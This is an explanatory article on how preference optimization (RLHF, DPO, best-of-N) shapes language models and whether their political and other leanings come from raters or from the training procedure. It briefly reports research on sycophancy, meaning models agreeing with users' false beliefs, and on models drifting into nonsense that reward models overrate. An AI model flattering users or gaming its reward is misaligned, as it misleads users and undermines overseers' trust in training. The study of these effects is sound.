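# Preference optimization in language models: passing on raters' preferences or adding distortions of its own

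## What does preference optimization do to a model?

Preference optimization trains a language model on comparisons. A rater, who may be a person or another model, reads two answers to the same prompt and marks the better one. Training then makes the model more likely to give answers like the preferred ones. The best-known form, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), became the main way of preparing chatbots for release in the early 2020s, and developers still use versions of it.

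Preference optimization makes models much more useful. It also tends to give them opinions and habits and to narrow the range of their answers, and researchers disagree about why. Training may simply pass on the raters' preferences, including those shaped by their backgrounds and instructions. Or the procedure may add tendencies that no rater asked for, or amplify slight ones. Both are plausible, because developers make many choices between collecting the first comparison and finishing the model, and only some of those choices concern what raters like.

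### From raw text to a finished model

Consider the prompt "Should the government cancel student debt?" and two candidate answers. Answer A argues for cancelling the debt and answer B argues against it. Both are accurate and clearly written.

Training begins with pretraining, in which the model learns to predict the next piece of text in an enormous collection, much of it from the web. A pretrained model can produce A or B, but it might just as well continue the prompt with reader comments or the opening of a newspaper column. Next, in supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the model learns to imitate example answers written by people or other models, after which it mostly responds to questions by answering them. Suppose it now gives A 40% of the time and B 60%, leaving aside all other answers. This version usually becomes the starting model for preference optimization.

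The developer then collects comparisons. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI did this for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. Forty contractors who had done well on a screening test wrote example answers and ranked the model's outputs. The SFT data covered about 13,000 prompts and the rankings about 33,000. The usual reason for asking raters to compare answers is that telling a good answer from a bad one is far easier than writing a good one (Lambert, *Preference Data*, a chapter of an online textbook on RLHF). Raters often mark their choice on a graded scale, from "A is much better" to "B is much better", but developers commonly reduce the mark to a win or loss before training, which discards how strongly the rater preferred one answer.

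Developers can't have people judge every answer a model writes during training, so they use the comparisons to train a second model, the reward model, to give any answer a score that predicts what raters prefer. In the last step, the language model answers new prompts, the reward model scores the answers, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm adjusts the language model to make high-scoring answers more likely. For InstructGPT, this step used 31,000 prompts and no human labels. Raters preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those of the original GPT-3, a model more than a hundred times larger.

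Pipelines in 2026 follow the same outline with different raters. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) describes the training of Olmo 3, a model whose developers publish their training data: SFT, then preference optimization, then reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. Of its roughly 260,000 preference pairs, 125,000 came from GPT-4.1 picking winners and losers among answers from 23 open models. Another 125,000 needed no judge because, as *Olmo 3* (2025) explains, the developers paired answers with deliberately worse ones, on the theory that a model learns more from the gap in quality between the two than from the quality of either. Anthropic still uses human raters. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 lists "preference selection" among its crowd workers' jobs, and says that post-training aims for behaviour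 that fits a written constitution. Nobody outside the leading companies knows how they mix human and machine judgments. Lambert adds that, as of 2026, no open model has come with fully open human preference data and an account of how its makers collected it, which makes it hard to trace a model's opinion back to a rater.

### Scores, and a penalty for drifting

To turn wins and losses into scores, developers usually rely on the Bradley-Terry model, an old statistical model of contests. It assumes that each answer has a hidden score r, and that the chance of A beating B depends only on the difference between the two scores:

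P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

This is the logistic function. Equal scores give each answer a 50% chance, a lead of 1 gives A about 73%, and a lead of 3 gives it about 95%. Adding the same amount to both scores doesn't change the probabilities. Training the reward model means choosing scores that make the recorded choices as probable as possible.

Assuming that every answer has a single score rules out circular preferences, where A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. In *From RLHF to Direct Alignment*, a survey of the theory, Raheja and Pochhi (2026) note that human preferences are sometimes circular, typically because different qualities decide different comparisons.

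With scores in hand, the language model could simply chase the highest one. Developers hold it back with a penalty for moving away from the starting model. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, write the resulting objective in its standard form:

maximize: average of r(y) − β × KL(π ‖ π_ref)

Here π is the model in training, π_ref is the starting model, and y is an answer that π gives. The KL divergence measures how far apart the two models are. It is the logarithm of the ratio of an answer's probability under π to its probability under π_ref, averaged over the answers that π gives. It is zero when the two models agree exactly and grows as they separate. β sets how heavily the divergence is penalized, so a small β means strong optimization. Some authors use β for the inverse, so in their results a large β means strong optimization. According to Rafailov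 and colleagues, the penalty keeps the model near the kind of text on which the reward model is accurate, and it prevents the model from giving only a single high-scoring answer.

The objective has an exact solution:

π*(y) = π_ref(y) × exp(r(y)/β) / Z

The formula multiplies each answer's starting probability by a factor that grows with its reward. It then divides by Z, the sum of these products over all possible answers, so that the probabilities add up to one. In the debt example, let r(A) = 1, r(B) = 0 and β = 1. Answer A's 40% becomes 0.4 × 2.718, or about 1.09, and answer B's 60% stays at 0.6. Dividing each by the total of 1.69 gives A about 64% and B about 36%.

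The formula's result always depends on the starting model. With the same rewards, a model that began at 10% for A would end far below 64%. An answer with a starting probability of zero stays at zero whatever its reward. A smaller β turns the same difference in rewards into a larger change in the odds, which is how a narrow lead among raters can grow. With no penalty, as Raheja and Pochhi point out, the best policy is to give the highest-reward answer every time.

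In practice, training only approximates this solution. Z is a sum over every possible answer, and there are too many answers for any computer to list, so developers use reinforcement learning to move the model towards the optimum in small steps.

### What DPO and best-of-N change

Direct preference optimization (DPO), the method that Rafailov and colleagues introduced, gets rid of the separate reward model. Their idea was to read the solution backwards. If the tuned model is the starting model reweighted by reward, then the reward must be recoverable from the two models:

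r(y) = β × log(π(y) / π_ref(y)) + β × log Z

The Z term is still impossible to compute, but it cancels because it is the same for A and B, and Bradley-Terry uses only the difference between their scores. This leaves a formula for the chance that A beats B in terms of the language model's own probabilities, and DPO adjusts those probabilities directly to fit the recorded choices. When a rater has preferred A, each training step makes A more likely relative to B, and the adjustment is larger if the model currently ranks B above A.

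DPO therefore keeps the Bradley-Terry assumption and aims at the same optimum as the reinforcement-learning version, but it typically learns from a fixed set of pairs, whereas the reinforcement-learning version keeps generating new answers and scoring them. Raheja and Pochhi observe that DPO's link to the starting model holds only at the solution and does not restrain the model during training, which they think explains why DPO overfits more easily. Many variants exist, and most change the preference model, the restraint, or the source of the pairs.

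In best-of-N selection, the starting model writes N answers, the reward model scores them, and the user gets the top one. The language model is not trained further. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, analyze a case with two equally likely answers, one of which has the higher reward. The better one is selected with probability 1 − 1/2^N, or 94% for N = 4. In the debt example, where A starts at 40%, four candidates would raise it to 87%. The size of A's lead in score makes no difference, because selection uses only the order.

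A larger N thus applies more optimization pressure, much as a smaller β does in training, although the conversion is rougher than researchers used to think. Many papers took log N − (N − 1)/N to be the exact KL divergence from the starting model, but Beirami and colleagues proved that it is only an upper bound. Plain best-of-N also doesn't exactly match the reweighted solution above. *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025) analyses a softened selection rule that approaches it, with a gap that shrinks in proportion to 1/N.

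### Where something can enter

The raters are an obvious source of the preferences a model learns. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledged that InstructGPT had learned what a particular group liked, chiefly the hired raters and OpenAI's own researchers, rather than human values at large. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023) reports that OpenAI selected raters partly for agreement with its researchers' judgments, that about half of them were Filipino or Bangladeshi, and that about half were between 25 and 34 years old.

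Raters also work from instructions, which Lambert describes as long documents full of priorities and corner cases. If raters are told to favour answers that commit to a position, a firm answer could beat a hedged one even if no rater has a view on student debt. The models that write the candidate answers also affect the result, because raters can only choose among the answers they are shown, and a weak answer can win if its rival is worse. If the model makes a weak case against cancelling debt, B loses because it is badly argued, but the record looks the same as if raters disliked its conclusion.

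The reward model learns from a limited number of comparisons but has to score answers that no rater has seen. Casper and colleagues note that many different scoring rules fit the same data, and some of them reward the wrong feature. If the answers raters preferred happened to sound confident, the reward model may give confident answers higher scores even where confidence is out of place.

The effect of pooling different raters' preferences is easier to overlook. The studies that Casper and colleagues cite found agreement rates of 63% to 77%, both among raters and between raters and researchers. Standard practice still fits one score per answer and treats disagreement as noise, and Casper and colleagues conclude that "the majority wins". The lost information may be impossible to recover. Raheja and Pochhi cite a proof that pairwise comparisons alone cannot reveal whether the raters fell into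 distinct groups.

The remaining influences are the optimizer and the starting model. Reinforcement learning rewards a model for often giving high-scoring answers, not for matching the spread of opinion among raters. Without a KL penalty to keep them close to the starting model, language models often drift into nonsensical text that the reward model scores well. The starting model also has whatever lean it picked up from web text and example answers. The exact solution to the KL-penalized objective carries that lean over, because it multiplies the starting model's probability for each answer by a factor that depends on the answer's score.

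### One effect, two explanations

Finished models often lean strongly to one side on questions that divide people. In *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment*, Sauter and Schirmer (2026) gave 22 models deliberately ambiguous moral dilemmas, each pitting a rule such as "do not kill" against a good outcome. Each model answered each dilemma 60 times, with varied wording and order. For 19 of the 22, the median probability of breaking the rule was below one half, and for most providers the newer releases tended to fall below one quarter. Models in a 2023 study of the same dilemmas had been much closer to one half.

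Pradhan, Fore and colleagues (2026), in *Advising or Convincing?*, found something similar with 220 contested questions, such as student debt. They made six models pick a side six times per question. A model's six picks on a question split evenly in only 13 of 1,320 cases, compared with about 410 expected from coin flips. On public policy, Muse Glimmer 30B took a strong position on 73% of the questions and Claude Sonnet 5 on 4%. Both studies looked only at finished models, so neither shows which stage of training is responsible.

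Casper and colleagues had already met this difficulty in their 2023 survey. They listed biased raters as a problem with human feedback, and mode collapse, the loss of variety in a model's answers, as a problem with optimization. Yet they cited the same study of language models' political opinions as evidence of both problems, of the first because the models had become more politically biased after RLHF, and of the second because the range of views they expressed had narrowed. They wrote that the cause of the political bias "remains unclear".

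Suppose that the tuned model now argues for cancelling student debt 95 times in 100. One explanation is content transmission, in which the effect follows the preferences in the data. In that case, raters or their instructions strongly favoured arguments for cancellation, and if they had favoured arguments against it, the model would argue against it just as reliably. The other explanation is procedural distortion, in which the effect comes from how developers model, pool and optimize preferences. Raters may have been almost evenly divided, and training may have amplified a slight majority into near certainty. Or raters may have cared only about clarity, while the reward model gave higher scores to a phrase that happened to be more common in arguments for cancellation.

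Raters' preferences and the training procedure can also combine to produce a single effect, with the preferences setting its direction and the procedure causing most of its size. If the starting model already argued for cancellation 90 times in 100, preference optimization accounts for little of the final 95. The figure of 95 is compatible with all of these explanations, so telling them apart requires examining the model before training and the preferences used to train it.

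## What would show whether an effect was passed on or added?

Content transmission and procedural distortion are both claims about how the model would have turned out if it had been trained differently. The first implies that reversing the preferences in the data, and changing nothing else, would have reversed the model's lean on student debt. The second implies that handling the same preferences differently would have weakened, removed or reversed that lean. Retraining the model with one thing changed can often establish either claim, but observing the finished model can't.

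"Passed on" and "added" are not standard terms. Researchers usually call an effect annotator bias when they trace it to raters and algorithmic bias when they trace it to the model or its training. *A survey on bias in machine learning research* (2023) defines algorithmic bias as bias that the model amplifies or introduces. In *Distortion of AI Alignment*, Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) use "distortion" as a technical term for the worst-case ratio between the highest average satisfaction a model could give its users and the average that the trained model gives them. That ratio measures a loss to users and doesn't show where a trait came from.

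*Fuck the Algorithm* (Stinson, 2025) recounts an earlier version of this dispute, a 2020 argument over a program that sharpened a blurred photograph of Barack Obama into the face of a white man. Yann LeCun, then Facebook's chief AI scientist, blamed the training photographs and said that the same system trained on a dataset from Senegal would make everyone look African. Stinson replies that a rule can do harm even when the data are accurate. Toronto-area school boards assigned pupils to online classes in alphabetical order and were slow to hire enough teachers. Children whose surnames began with Z, most of them Chinese-Canadian, waited two extra weeks. Their surnames affected how long they waited only because the boards assigned pupils alphabetically.

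### Direction and size

An effect's direction and size can also have different sources. Ferrara, Rumi and Bonchi (2026), in *BA-DPO*, signed every answer in a preference dataset with a name and had sixty simulated raters vote on the pairs. Two-thirds of the raters belonged to groups that tended to favour names associated with Black Americans, and the rest belonged to a group that leaned the other way. When two answers differed only in the name, the one with a name associated with Black Americans won about 67% of the votes. DPO raised a small model's use of such names from 52% to 99% of the time. The votes explain the direction of this change but not why a two-to-one preference became near certainty, so most of the effect's size came from training.

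Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, derive a formula that separates the two. For any trait that an answer either has or lacks, optimization changes the trait's frequency by

p(1 − p) × (m₁ − m₀) / Z

Here p is the share of the starting model's answers that have the trait, m₁ is the average of exp(r/β) over those answers, and m₀ is the same average over the answers without the trait. Z again makes the probabilities add up to one. (Shapira and colleagues use β for what is 1/β here.) The direction of the change depends only on whether m₁ or m₀ is larger. The factor p(1 − p) is largest when half of the starting model's answers have the trait and zero when all or none do. Under weak optimization, the direction depends on which group of answers has the higher average reward, and β affects only the size of the change.

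Strong optimization can also reverse the direction of an effect. Suppose half of the starting model's answers argue for cancelling student debt. Every answer against cancellation scores 1. Of the answers in favour, 99 in 100 score 0 and the remaining one scores 5. With β = 2, the share in favour falls from 50% to 40%, as the average scores would suggest. With β = 0.5, it rises to 97%, because the exponential gives the rare high-scoring answer much more weight. The preferences and the reward model are the same in both cases, so the reversal comes from the change in β.

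### Six tests

The table shows what each explanation predicts in its pure form. Real effects are often mixtures, so a test may give a partial result.

| Test | Content transmission predicts | Procedural distortion predicts |
|---|---|---|
| Reverse the labels or change the raters | The effect reverses or follows the new raters | The effect stays much the same |
| Keep the data and change the algorithm or β | The effect stays much the same | The effect grows, shrinks or reverses |
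| Use synthetic labels with no rater bias | The effect disappears | The effect remains |
| Compare the model's spread of answers with the raters' | The shares roughly match | The shares differ, usually because the model is more one-sided |
| Raise the optimization pressure in steps | The effect levels off near the raters' preferences | The effect goes past them or changes direction |
| Change only the starting model | The same effect appears | The same effect appears |

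**Reversing the labels.** In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) had a model write a supporting and an opposing answer to each of 9,453 prompts on topics such as immigration. They trained once with the supporting answers labeled as winners and once with the labels reversed. The text was identical in both runs, so the labels must account for any systematic difference. Under DPO, a Llama 3 model moved strongly towards supporting immigration when the supporting answers were the winners, but only partway towards opposing it when the labels were reversed. Fine-tuning had already given the model a supportive lean, so a lopsided result like this doesn't by itself indicate procedural distortion.

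A successful reversal also doesn't prove that raters wanted the effect. *Bias In, Bias Out?* (2019) analyses a decision-maker who discriminates against a group when selecting people, and an algorithm trained on the records of those selected. Only the group's strongest members are selected, so the group looks good in the records and the algorithm can favour it. This effect depends on the decision-maker's bias but goes in the opposite direction.

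Researchers can also look for influential labels without a full rerun. *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions* (2025) estimates which labels in an Anthropic dataset push a reward model towards long or sycophantic answers. Annotators, including some of the paper's authors, judged pairs again without seeing the original labels. They disagreed with those labels more often among the 100 most suspicious pairs than among 100 random ones. This is evidence that raters contributed to the bias, but it doesn't show how much optimization added afterwards.

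One test is to change the algorithm or β while keeping the preference pairs the same. When Bhatia and colleagues ran the same pairs through three algorithms, the model's stances shifted by different amounts, so the procedure matters. But this kind of test can't show which algorithm is faithful to the raters' preferences, and one algorithm may simply optimize more strongly than another.

A comparison within a single run avoids that problem. Ferrara and colleagues also trained on the judgments of 227 real raters, who favoured much longer answers and answers with Markdown formatting about equally, each winning about 73% of the time. DPO lengthened a small model's answers by a third, from 289 tokens to 385, but the share with Markdown rose only from 58% to 62%, which is within the noise. Preferences of similar strength had very different effects, although a token count and a share of answers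 are hard to compare. DPO itself may be responsible. *Eliminating Biased Length Reliance of Direct Preference Optimization via Down-Sampled KL Divergence* (2024) argues that DPO gives longer answers more weight because it sums over tokens. But when Ferrara and colleagues tried the correction proposed in that paper, answers were slightly longer than with ordinary DPO.

One test is to remove the raters and see whether the effect remains. In *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026), an exact rule marks each output valid or invalid, so no rater's taste can narrow the results. The models are tiny and choose each symbol based only on the one before it. With β at 0.02, they produced valid output 99.6% of the time, but their entropy, a measure of variety, fell close to zero. The same happened from eight random starting models. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement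 Learning* (2026) reviews similar collapses in other areas of reinforcement learning, where models settle on a few solutions although many earn nearly equal rewards. Optimization can therefore destroy variety without raters. These results don't show how much of the loss in a commercial chatbot comes from optimization, because its raters may also have preferred familiar answers.

One test is to compare the spread of a model's answers with the spread of raters' preferences. In *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024) imagine that 51% of raters prefer one answer and 49% the other. Without a KL penalty, training would make the model give the first answer 100% of the time, however accurate the reward model. To run the test on a real model, researchers need the raters' shares on the same question and a reason to think that the model ought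 to match them. The shares are also ambiguous, because a 67% win rate could mean that two-thirds of raters always prefer an answer or that every rater prefers it two-thirds of the time.

Shapira and colleagues took prompts in which a user states a false belief and sorted them by whether a reward model gave higher average scores to agreement or to correction. They then increased the optimization pressure by using best-of-N selection with larger values of N. Agreement became more common on the first set of prompts and less common on the second, so the direction of the same optimizer's effect depended on the reward. However, this test can't distinguish an error in the reward model from a real preference, which would require new judgments from raters. In the debt example, the rare answer scoring 5 might be the one raters would like most, or it might be nonsense that the reward model overrates.

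Much of the evidence compares a pretrained model with the chatbot built from it, a weaker comparison because it mixes the effects of SFT and preference optimization. In Bhatia and colleagues' experiments, SFT on real chatbot conversations raised a Llama 3 model's probability of taking a neutral stance on immigration by 38 percentage points. Preference optimization on standard datasets then changed the models' stances much less. Anyone who saw only the first and last models could credit preference optimization with a change that SFT had made. Shapira and colleagues similarly describe research on sycophancy as mostly observational and unable to separate the learned reward from the optimizer.

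### Cases that are hard to classify

Raters who follow labelling guidelines pass on the developer's preferences. The effects of the guidelines count as content transmission even if no rater shares those preferences, because different guidelines would have produced different labels and a different model. The effects of working conditions count too. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) includes fatigue and interface design among the things that alter raters' judgments, and *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) argues that developers should audit for such influences. If tired raters pick short answers, a model that learns to be brief has learned the labels correctly. Suresh and Guttag (2019), in *A Framework for Understanding Unintended Consequences of Machine Learning*, would call the problem with these labels measurement bias, meaning that the label is a poor proxy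 for what the developer wanted to know.

Showing that an effect came from the content of raters' preferences does not justify it. Stinson distinguishes where a bias is located from who is responsible for it, and the six tests address only its location. They also can't show whether the content deserved to be passed on. Ferrara and colleagues prove that comparisons alone cannot distinguish a trait that makes answers better from one that every rater is equally biased towards, because both would produce the same votes. The developer therefore has to decide which traits count as quality.

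The rule for combining raters' conflicting preferences is part of the procedure. Suppose 60 raters slightly prefer A and 40 strongly prefer B. Counting wins favours A, while weighting each preference by its strength could favour B. With the same raters, the choice of rule can therefore determine the direction of an effect as well as its size. Gölz and colleagues describe standard training, which uses a single set of scores, as building a "mythical" representative user. Suresh and Guttag call the general problem aggregation bias. It arises only if raters disagree, so it depends on the data as well as the procedure.

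The choice of β is also part of the procedure, but β has no neutral setting. Every run needs some value, and whether a particular value makes an effect too large depends on what the model is supposed to match.

Traits of the models that wrote the candidate answers are the hardest to classify. Suppose a strong model and a weak model write the candidates, and the strong one tends to argue for cancelling student debt. Raters who care only about clarity will mostly pick the strong model's answers, and the tuned model may learn to favour cancellation. Reversing the labels would reverse this lean, as expected under content transmission. Hiring different raters who also valued clarity would not change the lean, but using different models to write the candidates would. The lean is therefore content from those models that the raters passed on unintentionally. If the reward model scores support for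 cancellation more highly than the winning answers warrant, the excess is procedural distortion.

### The starting model as a third source

Now suppose that the starting model argues for cancellation 90% of the time and that raters are indifferent. The two answers have equal rewards, so the exact solution leaves the model at 90%, a lean that came from earlier training. Reversing the labels or changing β makes no difference.

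Xiao and colleagues count this as algorithmic bias because the KL penalty carries the starting model's lean into the result. Removing the penalty would leave the lean unprotected, but the same penalty would carry over a different lean from a different starting model. It therefore makes more sense to say that the lean comes from the earlier training and that the penalty passes it on.

The starting point also matters for the reward model, which developers normally build from a language model. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, trained reward models from Llama and Gemma, two families of open models, with identical preferences and settings. They then had each one score single words as answers to questions such as what the greatest thing ever is. The Llama version ranked words about achievement and freedom higher than the Gemma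 version did, and words about love and relationships lower. With about 77,000 comparisons, the gap narrowed early in training, stabilized about a third of the way through and never closed. Training on around 100,000 comparisons from another dataset brought the two much closer together, but a reward model built from Qwen, a third family, still differed from both after as many comparisons. *RewardBench 2* (2025) similarly reports that reward models slightly favour answers written by the language model they were built from, whatever preference data they learned from.

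Researchers can compare the influence of the starting model with that of the data by varying both. In *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025) trained all four combinations of two pretrained models and two fine-tuning datasets, then measured 32 cognitive biases, such as the pull of an irrelevant number on an estimate. They repeated each run with three random seeds, because retraining on the same data also changes a model slightly by chance. Models with the same pretrained origin had more similar biases than models with the same fine-tuning data. The study used SFT, so its result may not hold for preference optimization, but the same design would work there.

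Random rewards are the extreme case, since they contain no preferences to pass on. *Checking the Checkers* (2026) reviews experiments in which reinforcement learning with random rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on a mathematics benchmark by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 for correct rewards. Llama and OLMo 2 models gained little or got worse from the same training, so the procedure can't be the whole explanation. One theory is that clipping, a limit on the size of each training update, amplified Qwen's existing tendency to reason in code. Another is that Qwen had already seen the test. Given the first 60% of each problem, it could reconstruct the rest for 54.6% of them, compared with 3.8% for Llama 3.1 8B. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) reports gains from random rewards in stronger Llama and QwQ models too, and disputes that the effect is peculiar to Qwen. Researchers haven't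 settled on an explanation, but in each one the gain depends on what the model could do before reinforcement learning.

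## Do raters' opinions, instructions and backgrounds reach the model?

If preference optimization passes on what raters prefer, then changing the raters or their instructions should change the model. In several recent experiments, researchers made such changes and the models changed too, usually in the expected direction. The differences were often small, though, and their size depended strongly on the training method. Older evidence from comparing released models with opinion polls is better known but much weaker.

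### Who rated InstructGPT's answers

OpenAI described its InstructGPT raters in unusual detail. Ouyang and colleagues screened applicants for agreement with the researchers and skill at recognizing sensitive text. Nineteen of the roughly forty raters later filled in an anonymous survey. About three-quarters of the nineteen were under 35, nobody was 65 or older, and nine in ten had a university degree. The survey covered gender, ethnicity, nationality, age and education but not politics or income, so it gives no direct evidence of the raters' political views.

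Other people's preferences also affected the labels. The researchers wrote the instructions and answered questions about hard cases in a shared chat room. Most prompts came from OpenAI's customers. The company had admitted them from a waitlist that began with its own employees. Few of these prompts called for a political opinion. In the reward model's training data, about 8% of prompts called for opinionated content and 1% for a moral judgment.

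Ouyang and colleagues tested whether the model had learned the quirks of particular people. They hired more raters from the same vendors, without the screening test, and kept their labels out of training. The new raters preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 about as often as the original ones did. The researchers also split the original raters into five groups and trained reward models on four groups at a time. These reward models predicted 72.4% of the choices made by raters in the training groups and 69.6% of those made by raters in the group left out. Two raters agreed about 73% of the time, so there was little room to do better. Individual quirks therefore explain little of what the model learned. But comparing the groups can't reveal a taste that the whole workforce shared, because every group came from the same pool.

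### From a written instruction to a habit

InstructGPT has a habit of hedging, which Ouyang and colleagues suspect comes partly from their instructions to raters. When a user asked what happens if you fire a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed, the model replied that nobody could accurately predict the result, then listed the factors involved before suggesting some outcomes, such as the destruction of the pumpkin. The researchers had told raters to reward "epistemic humility", or openness about what one doesn't know. Raters may then have picked hedged answers even to questions with a clear answer, and the reward model would have learned to score hedging highly.

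Each step is plausible, but nobody trained a second InstructGPT without the instruction for comparison. Ouyang and colleagues call for more study of how different instructions affect the labels and the model.

The guidelines' order of priorities may have had a similar effect. While labelling the training data, raters put helpfulness to the user above truthfulness and harmlessness. The finished model did what users asked. When asked to be respectful, it produced about 25% fewer toxic outputs than GPT-3, but when asked for toxic text, it produced far more. OpenAI then evaluated the model by the opposite priorities, with raters putting truthfulness and harmlessness first. SFT had also taught the model to follow instructions, so the raters' priorities are probably only part of the explanation.

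### Comparing models with opinion polls

The best-known evidence about raters' backgrounds comes from Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023), in *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* They built OpinionQA, a set of 1,498 multiple-choice questions from Pew Research Center polls of Americans, and asked nine models from OpenAI and AI21 Labs these questions. Leaving aside refusals, they compared the probability each model gave to each answer with the answers of the US public and of 60 demographic groups.

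The answers usually form a scale, such as "A great deal" to "Not at all", and a near miss should count for less than an opposite answer. Santurkar and colleagues therefore used the Wasserstein distance, W, which is the least movement needed to turn one distribution into the other. Moving all of the probability by one step on the scale costs 1. For a question with N possible answers,

similarity = 1 − W / (N − 1)

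and a model's score is the average over all questions. Identical distributions score 1. Suppose that 60% of a group choose the first of four answers and 40% choose the last. For a model that always picks the first, 40% of the probability would have to move three steps, so W is 1.2 and the similarity is 0.6. A model can therefore give a group's most popular answer every time and still score poorly.

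The table shows scores for a base model, which has had only pretraining, and a model tuned with human feedback from each company.

| Group | OpenAI base (davinci) | OpenAI tuned (text-davinci-003) | AI21 base (j1-grande) | AI21 tuned (j1-grande-v2-beta) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very conservative | 0.772 | 0.661 | 0.805 | 0.778 |
| Moderate | 0.792 | 0.705 | 0.810 | 0.804 |
| Liberal | 0.774 | 0.721 | 0.786 | 0.788 |
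| Income under $30,000 | 0.801 | 0.692 | 0.825 | 0.813 |
| Income of $100,000 or more | 0.777 | 0.708 | 0.794 | 0.790 |

In this study's OpenAI scores, the tuned model is less similar than the base model to every group in the table. Its similarity to liberals and high earners fell least, which put them ahead of moderates and low earners. Researchers often cite the study as showing that human feedback moved models towards liberal, educated and wealthy people, but that oversimplifies these scores.

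The general fall occurred because text-davinci-003 gave more than 99% of its probability to one answer on most questions, whereas every group of people contains some disagreement. Santurkar and colleagues also compared the model with sharpened versions of each political group's opinions, in which the most common answer took nearly all the probability. On contentious topics, the model came close to the sharpened views of liberals and moderates. For example, it approved of Joe Biden with a probability above 99%, although real Democrats are far more divided. Raters' preferences could explain why the model favoured the liberal answer, but not why it almost never gave another one.

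Even the link between the political lean and the raters is uncertain. Santurkar and colleagues note that the groups closest to OpenAI's tuned models resemble the InstructGPT raters, who were mostly young and had degrees, but caution that OpenAI has not said who rated answers for its commercial models. All nine models scored low on matching the opinions of people over 65, who were missing from the InstructGPT survey, and these nine included base models that had never learned from raters. AI21's tuned model stayed close to its base model, so human feedback doesn't always produce the shift. Like other comparisons of base and tuned models, this one doesn't separate the effects of SFT from those of preference optimization, and the two models may also differ in their pretraining.

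Later studies indicate that the leftward lean is not just a product of Pew's multiple-choice questions. *PoliticsBench* (2026) had eight models play out 20 scenarios over several turns and scored their positions from −100 (most conservative) to +100 (most liberal). Seven of the models averaged between 19 and 39. The eighth, Grok, leaned slightly right on average, but not by a statistically significant amount. *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025) compared models with American voters on 46 policy questions. The most liberal models were well to the left of the average strong Democrat, and even the most conservative were close to the average weak Democrat.

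These results are less informative about raters. Companies with different workforces have produced models with a similar lean, which could come from similar raters, similar guidelines or similar web text. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) points out that it is unclear how the general attitudes that surveys measure relate to people's preferences between particular answers. For example, a rater who supports gun control may still choose the better-written argument against it.

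### Training the same model on different raters

A better test is to train copies of one model on different people's judgments and keep everything else the same. Törnberg, Heseltine and colleagues (2026), in *Political Sorting Can Drive AI Models Apart Through User Feedback*, did this with simulated raters, whose politics they could set exactly. They chose 500 OpinionQA questions on which Democrats and Republicans differ most and had a model write eight answers to each. A simulated rater then marked the answer most popular with its party as the winner and the least popular as the loser. They used DPO to train one copy on a pool of raters that was 90% Democratic and the other on a pool that was 90% Republican.

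On 160 new questions that also divide the parties, the two copies of Qwen2.5-1.5B chose different answers 41% of the time, compared with 21% for GPT-OSS-20B and 12% for Mistral-7B. Törnberg and colleagues repeated the experiment five times with each model, and every time the copy with mostly Democratic raters gave answers that were, on average, more popular with Democrats. If the direction were random, each model would have a 1 in 32 chance of producing this result all five times.

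Two copies trained on the same pool would also differ a little by chance, but the main experiment did not include such a pair. A smaller experiment with Qwen2.5-0.5B gives a rough estimate of this difference. Copies trained on opposite pools disagreed on 31.9% of questions, compared with 3.8% for copies both trained on feedback from the general population. Mixing in more general feedback steadily reduced the disagreement. Each figure comes from a single run.

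The raters' politics also affected the models' answers on topics left out of training. Törnberg and colleagues removed one subject area at a time from training, such as foreign policy or economic policy, and tested the copies only on that area. Qwen2.5-1.5B kept between two-thirds and four-fifths of the partisan gap, or slightly more, depending on the prompt's wording. Mistral did so reliably only on economic policy and welfare. GPT-OSS gave different answers, but their political direction varied with the subject and the prompt.

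With gentler training, the two copies disagreed on only 3.1% of questions for Qwen and 3.8% for Mistral. The raters' politics determined the direction of the change, but much of its size depended on the strength of training. The simulated raters were also more partisan than real people, because a simulated Democrat always prefers the most popular answer among Democrats, even if barely half of them would choose it.

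Companies could end up with a politically lopsided pool of raters if they train on feedback from their own users. Törnberg and colleagues cite an experiment in which 1,884 Americans chose among AI systems. Republicans were more likely than Democrats to pick Grok, and Democrats were more likely to pick Claude, even when the experimenters paid for accurate answers. Companies have not made public whether their feedback is this lopsided or how much of it they train on.

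For *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) recruited 1,095 people in the United States and Germany. Each person rated five answers to gender-related prompts for toxicity, emotional awareness and three other qualities, which gave 27,375 ratings. Men rated the answers 18% less toxic than women did. Conservatives gave higher ratings for emotional awareness than liberals did, and Black raters gave higher ratings for it than White raters did.

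Ali and colleagues then used DPO to train separate versions of seven models, with 1 to 14 billion parameters, on equal numbers of ratings from each group. GPT-4o-mini scored the results and agreed with human experts 85% of the time. Averaged over the seven models, training on women's ratings instead of men's lowered toxicity by 0.035, or about 3.5 percentage points. Training on liberals' ratings instead of conservatives' raised emotional awareness by 0.049, and training on White raters' ratings instead of Black raters' raised it by 0.046. All three differences were statistically significant. Each appeared only in the quality the raters had judged, so training on women's toxicity ratings instead of men's did not change emotional awareness. The researchers did not compare models trained on German and American raters.

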